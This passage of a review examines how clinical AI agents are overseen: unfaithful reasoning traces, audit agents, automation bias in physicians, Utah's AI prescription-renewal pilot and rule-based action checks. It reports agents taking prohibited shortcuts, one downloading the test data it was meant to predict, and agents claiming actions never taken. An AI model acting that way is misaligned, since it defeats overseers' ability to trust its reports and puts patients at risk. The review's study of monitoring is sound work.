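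*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) changed clinically meaningful details in medical questions and tested whether 14 models responded to the changes. On average, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. Inserting errors into the reasoning left accuracy about the same, and asking for reasoning brought no improvement over asking for an answer directly.

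Keeping the original answer was usually not a mistake, because two clinicians judged it still defensible after nearly all of these edits. The evidence against the models is that their reasoning did not account for the new detail, while a doctor would normally say why it made no difference. The 72.9% average may not describe the best current models, since the panel also included small, older medical models such as Meditron-7B.

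Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness at all. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites one paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, and another arguing that the measured rate depends on how researchers classify the text. A more direct method is to intervene inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features that are active both when the model predicts an answer and when it writes its reasoning, removes them, and measures the change in the probability of the answer $\hat{y}$:

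$$\Delta p = P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}) - P(\hat{y} \mid \mathbf{r}'),$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the model's internal state during the reasoning and $\mathbf{r}'$ is the same state without those features. Removing an equal number of random features provides a comparison. If the shared features matter much more than the random ones, the reasoning and the answer depend on the same concepts. A hospital can't run this test on a commercial model, because it needs access to the model's internal workings.

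These medical studies all used exam-style questions, which a model can often answer without writing out any steps. In a long task, the model may depend more on its reasoning text. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models could add up far more numbers in one turn than non-reasoning models. A model that needs its written steps to reach a result is less able to write steps unrelated to that result. But this argument applies better to calculations than to judgements, such as choosing between two diagnoses, where a model may have reached an answer before it writes its first line.

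A doubt or admission in the text of a run, such as a remark that some distances were "simulated", is worth following up, but the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A fluent rationale may even do harm by making a wrong order more convincing, because people tend to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it (automation bias).

### When the provider hides the reasoning

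Often the reviewer can't read the original reasoning. OpenAI has withheld the raw reasoning of its commercial reasoning models since it released the first in 2024, and shows users a summary instead. When Chatrath and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 at three levels of reasoning effort, their traces did not even include a count of how much the model had reasoned. The total text it produced rose by 72% between the lowest and highest levels, while accuracy went from 71.6% to 72.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

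A summary of the model's reasoning adds a second source of error. The reasoning may not reflect what caused the action, and the summary may then misrepresent the reasoning, for instance by omitting a brief doubt that the model expressed and then ignored. When the provider withholds the full reasoning, outside researchers also cannot delete or corrupt steps in it, so only the provider can run the tests described above.

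Hiding the reasoning matters less if the hospital never relied on it. Chatrath and colleagues found the prohibited shortcuts by scoring only the final report and the logged tool calls. A hospital can keep these reports and logs with any model, and can also require the agent to briefly justify each proposed order and cite the results it used. The justification may be unfaithful too, but a pharmacist can check the cited results against the record without knowing how the model reached its decision.

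### Eleven seconds for each tool call

Reading a trace takes time that clinicians rarely have. The tasks in PhysicianBench needed 27 tool calls on average. A physician who spends five minutes checking a run of that length has about 11 seconds for each call. GPT-5.5 made about 42 calls per task, which leaves about 7 seconds for each.

A single result in that benchmark could be as long as 10,000 characters, or roughly 1,700 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a physician would need seven minutes to read it, which is longer than the time available for the whole run, so in practice the physician would skim.

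Checking a random sample of calls doesn't help much. If one of the 27 calls contains the error and the physician spends a full minute on each of five, the chance of checking the wrong call is about 19%. A better method is to start from the proposed action and check the few results it depends on. In the adrenal insufficiency case, that would mean looking up the aldosterone level and the note on the cause of the disease before approving fludrocortisone. This finds errors in the evidence the agent used, but it won't reveal a search the agent should have made.

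Even brief checks take a lot of time when an agent does many tasks. Staff at Duke gave Scout 80,465 tasks in 11 months. Checking each one for five minutes would have taken about 6,700 hours, the work of three or four full-time employees, and used up much of the time Scout saved. In the crossover trial, Scout cut the time for reviewing records by 37.6%. At that rate, five minutes of checking would cancel the saving on any task that takes less than about 13 minutes by hand.

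Running the agent again takes less work than reading its trace, but it misses errors the agent repeats, as in the eye study. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on 148 cases. Depending on the system, 14% to 21% of cases got the same wrong verdict all three times.

### Agents that audit other agents

Another way to save time is to have a second agent read the trace. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent*, working in the Stanford group that built the Virtual Biotech. Their research agent stores each query, report and code version at a checkpoint. An audit agent can search these checkpoints, answer questions about them and rerun an analysis.

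The test used an astronomy task, classifying variable stars. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from the final report of each of three systems: DiscoveryAgent, a commercial research agent called Kosmos, and a general coding agent. They falsified 25 of each set of 50, for example by inflating a result or deleting a caveat, and repeated this with five different selections. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol had to find the false claims.

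They scored it with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged claims that were false, and recall $R$, the share of false claims that it flagged:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

| System under audit | F1 with the trace | F1 with the report alone | An error that auditors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | 0.965 | 0.268 | |
| Kosmos | Lower | 0.135 | Data coverage raised from 44.3% to 58.7% (3 of 6 auditors found it) |
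| Coding agent | Lower | 0.315 | Deleted warning about reusing validation data (0 of 3 found it) |

An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.667, because half of them were false. Without a trace, the auditor scored far below that, so it missed most of the false claims. These were hard to detect because a plausible number in a report gives no sign that somebody has changed it.

The auditors missed errors in the other two systems' reports even though the evidence was in the files. The true coverage figure in Kosmos's files was in a separate output that the main summary only referred to. The evidence for the deleted warning was scattered across several experiments. A complete log is therefore not enough if an auditor can't find the relevant entry, and many research agents don't provide a complete log. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems,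 mostly for computing research, and found that 83% had public code but only 38% had published the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run.

Queen and colleagues point out that the score of 0.965 measures whether a report matches its trace, not whether the research is correct. They falsified the claims after the work was finished, so the true value was always recorded. In the eye study, the reports and the code both gave 5,794 eyes, so comparing them would not have revealed any error.

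Audit agents sometimes find deeper errors. In a study of immune cells, DiscoveryAgent needed to identify related genes. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, so all genes beginning with "CD" became one family, though many of them have little in common beyond the prefix. An audit after the run found the mistake, which had compromised the conclusion of that round. In another project, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked the download and repeated the later work.

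Queen and colleagues also tested whether audit agents help people. Eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in a paper that contained 36 inserted ones. The four with an audit agent found 3.5 each on average, about a tenth of the total, and the four with only the paper and code found 0.25. The second group could not use any AI tools and did not have the checkpoints, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the auditor and how much from the better records. With four people in each group, the size of the difference is also uncertain.

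### Errors that the auditor shares with the author

An auditor can share the author's errors, just as repeated runs did in the eye study. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10% of its runs, and an auditor misses 20% of errors. If the two fail independently, an error gets past both in 2% of runs. Now suppose that the auditor has the same blind spot for half of the agent's errors and always misses those. With $e$ as the agent's error rate, $s$ as the shared half and $m$ as the auditor's miss rate for the rest, the share of runs with an undetected error is

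$$e\,[s + (1-s)\,m] = 0.10 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.06,$$

or three times as high.

The encephalopathy case suggests that such blind spots exist and that using another company's model as the auditor doesn't always remove them. The seven systems that declared the untested fluid free of infection ran on models from Anthropic, Google and three other developers. If one of them had audited another, it might well have accepted the conclusion. None of the five OpenAI systems made that claim, so the choice of auditor could still have mattered.

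CliniCARE-Bench may contain errors shared by the AI systems used to build it. Chatrath and colleagues took the correct verdicts from a vote among three systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Clinicians reviewed a sample and agreed with the vote in 64 of 70 cases, including all 46 in which the three systems were unanimous. But the clinicians worked from the systems' reports and did not search the records themselves. If all three systems had overlooked the same laboratory result, the clinicians could not have discovered the omission, and the benchmark would count the wrong verdict as correct.

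An auditor is more useful when it has information that the agent did not select. Before it reads the agent's report, it can use the original request and the patient's record to list the evidence it would expect. A fixed rule can also catch errors that both the agent and the auditor miss. For the encephalopathy question, software could reject "infection excluded" if it finds no fluid sample, though someone with enough medical knowledge would first have to write that rule.

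## Supervision by clinicians

Hospitals and regulators often argue that an agent is safe because a clinician approves everything it does. When Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the prescription pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill (*Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026).

Approval stops an error only if several things go right. The reviewer must see the facts that reveal the error, have time to consider them, recognise the error, be willing to overrule the agent, and act before the patient comes to harm. The chance that all five happen is

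$$P(\text{error stopped}) = p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\,p_5,$$

where each $p$ is the chance that one condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. If each is 90%, the review stops only about 59% of errors ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$).

The first two conditions often fail together. A reviewer who sees only the agent's diagnosis and proposed drug may find that they match, as in the adrenal insufficiency case, and most clinicians don't have time to read the whole trace. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people under heavy mental load were especially likely to skip their own checks of automated advice. Overloaded clinics, which have the most to gain from an agent, may therefore be the worst at supervising one.

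### Two experiments with 223 physicians

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) studied automation bias by testing whether physicians would notice that an AI system was wrong when the evidence was in front of them.

The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict the drug's effect, because it worked equally well in both groups in the first experiment and had no effect on anyone in the second. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

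| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Treated, if labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, if labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, highly sensitive | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, less sensitive | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

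The labels had a large effect on treatment (Cohen's $d$ of 0.91 and 0.95) and a somewhat smaller one on the ratings (0.70 and 0.69). Cohen's $d$ is the average gap between the two groups of patients, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across physicians. In the first experiment, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow it more closely.

The physicians' own choices helped to hide the error. They gave the drug to more of the patients labelled highly sensitive. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, that alone would mean that about 65% of those patients recovered, compared with 48% of the others. A physician who counted recoveries without separating treated from untreated patients would have concluded that the labels were right.

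The experiments don't show that AI labels are more persuasive than other labels, because they didn't include a group that received the same labels from a human expert or a group that received none. The physicians, recruited through an online survey platform, also knew nothing else about the disease, so it was reasonable to trust the system at first. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the ratings should still have reflected the outcomes of 60 patients. Their argument is fair, particularly for the second experiment, where physicians gave a useless drug a rating of 67.6.

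### Wrong advice with a supporting citation

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studies CORA, a system that is closer to a clinical agent. CORA searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks and cites the passages behind its answer. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer.

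The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven improved and one got worse. In total, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look proven even when the passage doesn't settle the question. If so, source links like those in Scout can make readers less careful as well as help them check.

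The figure of 8 in 23 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have already been persuaded by it and read the cited passages generously. The study had no control group, and part of the overall improvement may have come from the physicians thinking about each question twice.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed suggestions from a language model lowered participants' accuracy even though they had received training in AI.

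Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A real system that was wrong this often might lose its users' trust, so the experiment shows how strong the effect can be, not how common it is in practice.

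### When doctors do better with AI

Despite these results, doctors may do better with AI than without it. *AI Consilium* summarises three randomised trials that compared doctors using a language model with doctors using conventional resources. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. In their 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Everett and colleagues (2026) found that doctors made better diagnoses with AI, whether they used it for a first or a second opinion.

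However, in none of these trials did doctors with AI clearly outperform the AI alone. This is awkward for the approval argument, which assumes that a doctor removes the machine's errors without adding new ones. Suppose an agent proposes the right action with probability $a$. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its wrong proposals and mistakenly changes a share $h$ of its right ones. The accuracy after review is

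$$a + (1-a)\,c - a\,h,$$

so review improves accuracy only if $(1-a)\,c > a\,h$. If a reviewer corrects half of the errors of an agent that is right 90% of the time, review improves accuracy as long as the reviewer spoils fewer than 5.6% of the right proposals. With an agent that is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.5%.

But this calculation counts all mistakes equally. Blocking a correct renewal usually causes the patient a delay, while stopping a dangerous dose can prevent an injury. A hospital can therefore have good reason to keep a reviewer who slightly lowers the agent's overall accuracy.

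A trial in lung pathology shows that bad advice can be rarely harmful under good conditions. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read cases with and without an image-analysis model, in random order. They were more accurate with it, and accuracy got worse in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%). In 12 of the 32 (0.2% of all observations), the pathologist had adopted a wrong prediction. This rate is low mainly because the model was wrong only 120 times. The 12 cases are 10% of its wrong predictions, which is a better measure of how well the pathologists resisted them. That 10% still compares well with the results for radiologists and dermatologists, although the tasks differ too much to say why.

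### Overruling the agent in time

A reviewer who recognises an error may still hesitate to overrule the agent, especially if doing so carries a legal risk. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* presents a randomised experiment on how people judge such decisions. Participants, including German physicians, read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after chemotherapy. The versions differed in whether the AI had recommended a standard dose and whether the doctor had followed its advice. As the title indicates, following the AI's advice can protect a doctor from blame. Judgements of a written case may not match court decisions, but a doctor who expects such judgements has a reason to follow the AI's advice.

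The last condition, acting before harm, was not met in a case from England's National Health Service (NHS). *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a healthy London man in his twenties was invited to an eye screening for people with diabetes, although he did not have diabetes. The next day, at a routine blood test, he and a nurse looked through his record and found a summary by Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health.

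The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary described chest pain and probable angina due to heart disease. It also listed type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses, and gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital", in "Health City".

Staff were supposed to review every summary before filing it. According to an NHS representative, a medical summariser (usually an administrative role) noticed the mistake in this one and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The representative called this a one-off human error. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when a tool produces completely inaccurate summaries.

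Both explanations have some merit, but neither covers how the program handled an unfinished correction. The reviewer had the document, recognised the error and was willing to correct it, yet the false version could still enter the record. A program that saved the reviewer's edits automatically, or blocked the filing of a summary with an unfinished correction, would have prevented this failure. The error caused the man little more than an evening of worry, but a doctor treating him in an emergency could have relied on the same entry to choose his drugs.

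### What makes review work

Reviewers who decide before they see the agent's proposal, as is often suggested, at least have an opinion of their own to defend. This isn't sufficient, because physicians in the CORA study answered first and still gave up correct answers. Chanda and colleagues propose testing designs that warn when a search found only weak evidence, show whether a source proves an answer or is only about the same subject, and require a specific check before a doctor changes a decision.

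*Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert consensus on agents that talk to patients, which includes ranking alerts by importance and preserving the clinician's authority to override. Ranking should help when clinicians are short of time, because a reviewer who receives 60 equally prominent requests is likely to skim all of them.

A hospital also needs to measure how well its reviewers catch errors. Their rate of agreement with the agent is a poor measure, because a rate of 97% could come from careful review of a good agent or careless review of a bad one. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases in which the system is wrong. A hospital could get such results by placing orders known to be wrong in a training copy of the review queue and counting how many the reviewers stop.

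### Five levels of clinical autonomy

Whether a clinician approves each action is also the main dividing line in a scale by Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. The scale runs from A0 to A4 and applies to one action in one workflow, so the same agent can be at A1 for choosing a drug and A3 for booking an appointment. Applied to renewing lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, the levels could look like this:

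| Level | What the agent does | Who authorises this renewal |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the last refill, blood pressure and kidney results | The doctor, who decides and writes the prescription |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a 90-day renewal and gives reasons | The doctor, who decides and writes the prescription |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares a prescription that is ready to send | The doctor, who approves it before it goes out |
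| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends the renewal if the case meets fixed conditions, and otherwise refers it to a doctor | Nobody individually; an institution has approved this type of renewal in advance |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure over time and changes the dose as results arrive | Nobody individually, even when the treatment changes |

At A2, unlike at A1, the agent prepares actions that software can carry out. Liu and Liu require approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. By that standard, a doctor who clicks through a queue of renewals without looking at them is not supervising at A2, even if the software records an approval for each one.

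At A2 a person approves each case, but at A3 someone approves a category of patients and drugs in advance, without knowing who the patients will be. If the conditions for a drug's use omit something important, such as a recent fall in kidney function, every patient with that problem can receive the drug until someone notices. Liu and Liu therefore want a written record of what the agent may do and under which conditions, and a "safety case" that links this authority to evidence from the place where the agent works. They would also reduce or withdraw the agent's authority when those conditions no longer hold.

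Their paper is a proposal, and they say others still need to test whether different people would assign the same level to the same system. They don't treat A4 as a goal, and they accept that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

### From approval to sampling in Utah

Utah's pilot was designed to move from A2 to A3. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out three phases. Doctors review prescription renewals in advance for the first 250 patients, then afterwards for the next 1,000, and then check only a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The agent may never start a new drug or change a treatment, which rules out A4.

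The patient must prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The agent asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. Patients can ask for a human review at any time. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a doctor. A human check therefore remains at A3, although the pharmacist may know little about the patient's recent care.

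Sampling can reveal a recurring fault, but only after it has affected several patients. If doctors review a random share $f$ of renewals, and $n$ patients receive a renewal with the same fault, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

A doctor who checks a 5% sample of renewals has an even chance of catching at least one faulty renewal after 14 have occurred, or after seven with a 10% sample. This assumes that the doctor recognises the fault every time.

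Few patients have used the service so far. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that the service received 2,317 requests from January to September 2026 and that the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. It cites data obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. Doctors were still checking every renewal in July, and the September figures don't show whether any later renewal went out without a doctor's approval. Nonalgorithmic also describes the first phase as 250 requests for each group of medicines, not 250 patients in all, which would keep doctors in the process for much longer.

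Doctronic says its agent has agreed with doctors 97% of the time and caused no adverse events. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the true rate of harm could plausibly be about one in 200 even if none of those renewals caused harm. The agreement figure is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who sees the agent's recommendation first may be more inclined to agree with it.

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported a higher figure at the launch, with the agent's recommendations matching doctors' in more than 99% of cases. This is even weaker evidence because the figure probably comes from urgent-care consultations rather than renewals of long-term drugs. Doctronic's application cites a study in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of 500 such consultations.

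About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it knew of no serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctronic reported disagreements with doctors and rated their risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, but the office considered this unlikely to harm typical users.

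Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah has since added pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

### What the rules require in December 2026

In the United States, state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, according to ABC News. Utah agreed not to enforce some of its own rules for the pilot, but federal law still applies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions, and some experts think Doctronic's agent falls under its authority. Doctronic considers the agent part of medical practice, which the states regulate. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Prescriptions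 therefore still generally require a doctor's authorisation, with exceptions that depend on the state. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, but it doesn't require them to approve each action. Vinas and colleagues therefore overstate the Act when they describe it as barring AI systems from operating autonomously in high-risk areas such as healthcare. Article 14 also requires overseers to be aware of automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Each member state has its own rules on who may prescribe, so the Act alone would not permit an agent to renew a prescription.

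In the United Kingdom, the requirement depends partly on how a tool is classified. Annie was a Class I (low-risk) medical device. Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of Class I AI tools before anyone acts on it or enters it in a patient's record. If clinicians rely on a tool's output for decisions about care, the tool may belong in Class IIa, which has stricter controls. In the NHS case, a false diagnosis entered a patient's record despite the review requirement.

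### Delegation where doctors are scarce

The case for delegating to agents starts with patients who may otherwise go untreated, such as someone who would run out of blood pressure tablets. Doctronic states in its application that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

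The office also notes that a covering clinician handling ordinary renewals often works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. An agent that asks every patient about side effects could be more careful than the current system if these are the practices it would replace.

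Delegating routine cases could also improve supervision of the others. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an AI system act alone on some cases and assist clinicians with the rest. A doctor with an hour for 60 prescription renewals has one minute for each. If an agent handled 45 of them, the doctor would have four minutes for each of the remaining 15. But the benefit depends on the agent sorting the cases correctly, because no doctor would review a dangerous case that it misclassified as routine.

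The office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medication as prescribed. This figure is little evidence of how much faster renewals would help, since people also stop taking drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. The pilot would have to measure how many patients stay on treatment because of faster renewals.

The main objections concern what an agent can't observe and who is responsible for its mistakes. According to an article in Drug Topics (2026), a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, but Doctronic's agent can't. Critics also worry that people with an addiction could manipulate the agent, according to Axios, although the pilot excludes controlled substances.

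The list of permitted drugs is less cautious than the office implied when it defended the list by saying it excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memorandum proposes new checks for drugs on the original list: a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and current laboratory values before the release of anticoagulants such as apixaban. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. The proposals show that oversight can correct a mistake, but also that the original conditions were too loose. Loose conditions are the main danger at A3.

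Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody approves individual renewals. Utah agreed not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot.

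The shortage of doctors is a good reason to test delegation, but it doesn't make a given renewal safer. The shortage best supports A3 for drugs where a missed dose is more dangerous than an unnecessary refill and the patient can reliably report the main warning signs. Apixaban can be dangerous both to stop suddenly and to continue after a change in kidney function. For a drug like this, a short supply followed by a doctor's review would keep the patient on treatment without leaving the decision to the agent for long.

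## Automatic checks before an agent acts

Software can check every action an agent proposes, including those no clinician has time to read. It does this at the action boundary, after the agent proposes an action and before the action is carried out. The record hasn't changed at that point, so blocking a harmful action still prevents the harm. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, compares these checks with earlier and later ones. Software can review a whole plan before the run starts, but many agents choose each step only after seeing the last result, so they have no complete plan to review. An audit after the run covers everything the agent did but can't prevent any of it. Checks at the action boundary work for agents that plan as they go, though they can't assess steps the agent hasn't proposed yet.

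In the insulin pump design described in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026), a language model proposes doses but does not directly control the pump. Fixed code between the two calculates a limit from the patient's usual daily insulin and sensitivity to it, and reduces any larger dose to that limit. If blood glucose is already low and falling fast, the code rejects any extra dose. An invented dose below the limit still reaches the patient, and an upper limit doesn't help a patient who receives too little insulin, so the paper overstates the protection when it calls the pump "impervious" to isolated hallucinations by the model.

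### What each kind of check can catch

Permissions determine which tools an agent can use and which records it can open. Fixed rules check the details of an action against the record, for example whether a cited report exists, is current and belongs to this patient. A model checker is a second language model that judges whether the sources for a proposed action support it. A completion gate prevents a task from being marked as finished until software finds proof, such as the order the agent reported placing.

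Here is how these checks could, in principle, stop some of the failures from earlier sections:

| Proposed action | Check that could stop it |
|---|---|
| An agent meant only to search records places an order | Permissions |
| A diagnosis code goes into another patient's chart | A rule that compares record numbers |
| A summary cites a report that a radiologist has since corrected | A rule that compares versions |
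| A "possible" embolism becomes a definite one | A model checker that compares the entry with its source |
| A closing report lists a referral that the agent never ordered | A completion gate that looks for the order |
| A plan recommends fludrocortisone because of a misread hormone level | A model checker, if it also considers the patient's other results |

Rules are the better choice for any check they can perform. They catch every mismatched record number, an error that the models in *Clinical Agents Don't Care* almost always missed. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that simple rules can enforce many of the safety requirements in existing tests and eliminate a large class of violations without making agents less useful. Some requirements still need a model's judgement, because a rule can confirm that a report is current but not that its conclusion is right.

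Any check that can be uncertain also needs a threshold for how much doubt to accept. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), whose examples include computer commands, describes this choice with two quantities that depend on the threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{safety}(\theta) = 1 - \frac{\text{admitted actions that fail silently}}{\text{all admitted actions}}, \qquad \text{applicability}(\theta) = \frac{\text{correct actions admitted}}{\text{all proposed actions}}.$$

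The developer sets a minimum level of safety, then picks the threshold that allows the most correct actions while meeting it. The paper favours caution because an agent can recover from a wrongly refused action, while an undetected error may be permanent. This reasoning holds for a follow-up letter but is less convincing for an urgent anticoagulant, where delay can injure the patient.

### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

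The most detailed medical test of these checks is *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, from the Charité hospital in Berlin. In October 2026, its researchers ran six agents in a simulated radiology department with invented patients. Each task was to summarise a finding and record whether anyone had told the referring doctor, draft the radiology section for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan a cancer patient's treatment), or update the status of a recommended follow-up scan.

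The researchers wrote 48 scenarios, 16 for each kind of task. For 43 of them, they made a second version in which one document from outside the department contained a plausible but misleading statement, such as a letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. None of these statements gave the agent instructions, so the study didn't test prompt injection. Each agent attempted all 91 versions in three configurations, for a total of 1,638 runs:

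- **Permissions only.** Basic system checks confirmed, for example, that the agent's role allowed the action and that everything in it concerned the same patient.
- **Rules.** Eleven fixed rules also checked that cited sources existed, were current and belonged to the right patient and examination, and that the record contained any phone call or scan the agent claimed had happened. One rule rejected every status claim for which the researchers had defined no check.
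- **Rules and model checker.** The language model Gemma-4-31B also reviewed each action that passed the rules. It had access to every source the agent could open, and looked for overstated certainty, wrong timing, contradictions and important omissions.

When a check blocked an action, the agent was told the reason and could revise the action twice. Afterwards, a program that did not use a language model compared the agent's entries with a reference standard agreed on by three radiologists. An error counted as serious if it could immediately affect the patient's care.

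| | Permissions only | Rules | Rules and model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a serious error (95% confidence interval) | 19.4% (12.7–26.2) | 16.7% (11.0–22.3) | 13.2% (8.0–18.4) |
| Without a misleading statement | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| With a misleading statement | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

The intervals in the first row overlap mainly because the scenarios varied widely in difficulty. With permissions only, no agent made a serious error in 21 of the 48 scenarios, while all six did in three others. Comparing the configurations within each scenario removes much of this variation. In that comparison, both layers together lowered the rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The model checker accounted for 3.5 points (0.7 to 6.3). The rules accounted for 2.8 points, but the interval runs from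 a reduction of 6.1 to an increase of 0.5, so they may have had no effect.

These averages come from an exploratory analysis. The planned analysis tested each agent separately and found no clear effect for any of them. The choice of agent seems to have mattered more than the checks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made serious errors in 7.3% of runs with permissions only, while the other five agents made them in 11.5% to 17.7% of runs even with both layers. Another Claude model helped draft the scenarios, which may have given Sonnet an advantage.

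The rates also depend on how strictly the researchers marked omissions. In some serious errors, an agent closed a task without sending a required request for clarification. If these count as less serious when the agent itself mentioned the open question, the average rates fall to about 12%, 11% and 8%. The checks then lower the rate by fewer percentage points, but still by about a third.

### The agents read the misleading document and believed it

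Agents opened the misleading document in 642 of the 774 runs that contained one (83%). They opened it about as often in runs that ended in a serious error (135 of 162) as in runs that didn't (507 of 612). Most of the errors therefore occurred because agents misjudged the document, not because they failed to find it. Of the 268 seriously wrong statements in these runs, 156 (58%) cited the misleading document. Unlike the other agents, MiniMax M3 made most of its serious errors (28 of 41) without having first opened the document.

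In one scenario, a CT scan had shown an 18 mm mass on a patient's adrenal gland, and the report recommended an MRI within six months. The patient's family doctor wrote in a letter that, according to the patient, an MRI at another clinic had found nothing unusual, but no report of it was available. The correct response was to leave the follow-up open and ask for clarification. Four of the six agents made a serious error with permissions only, and three of those four still did with both layers.

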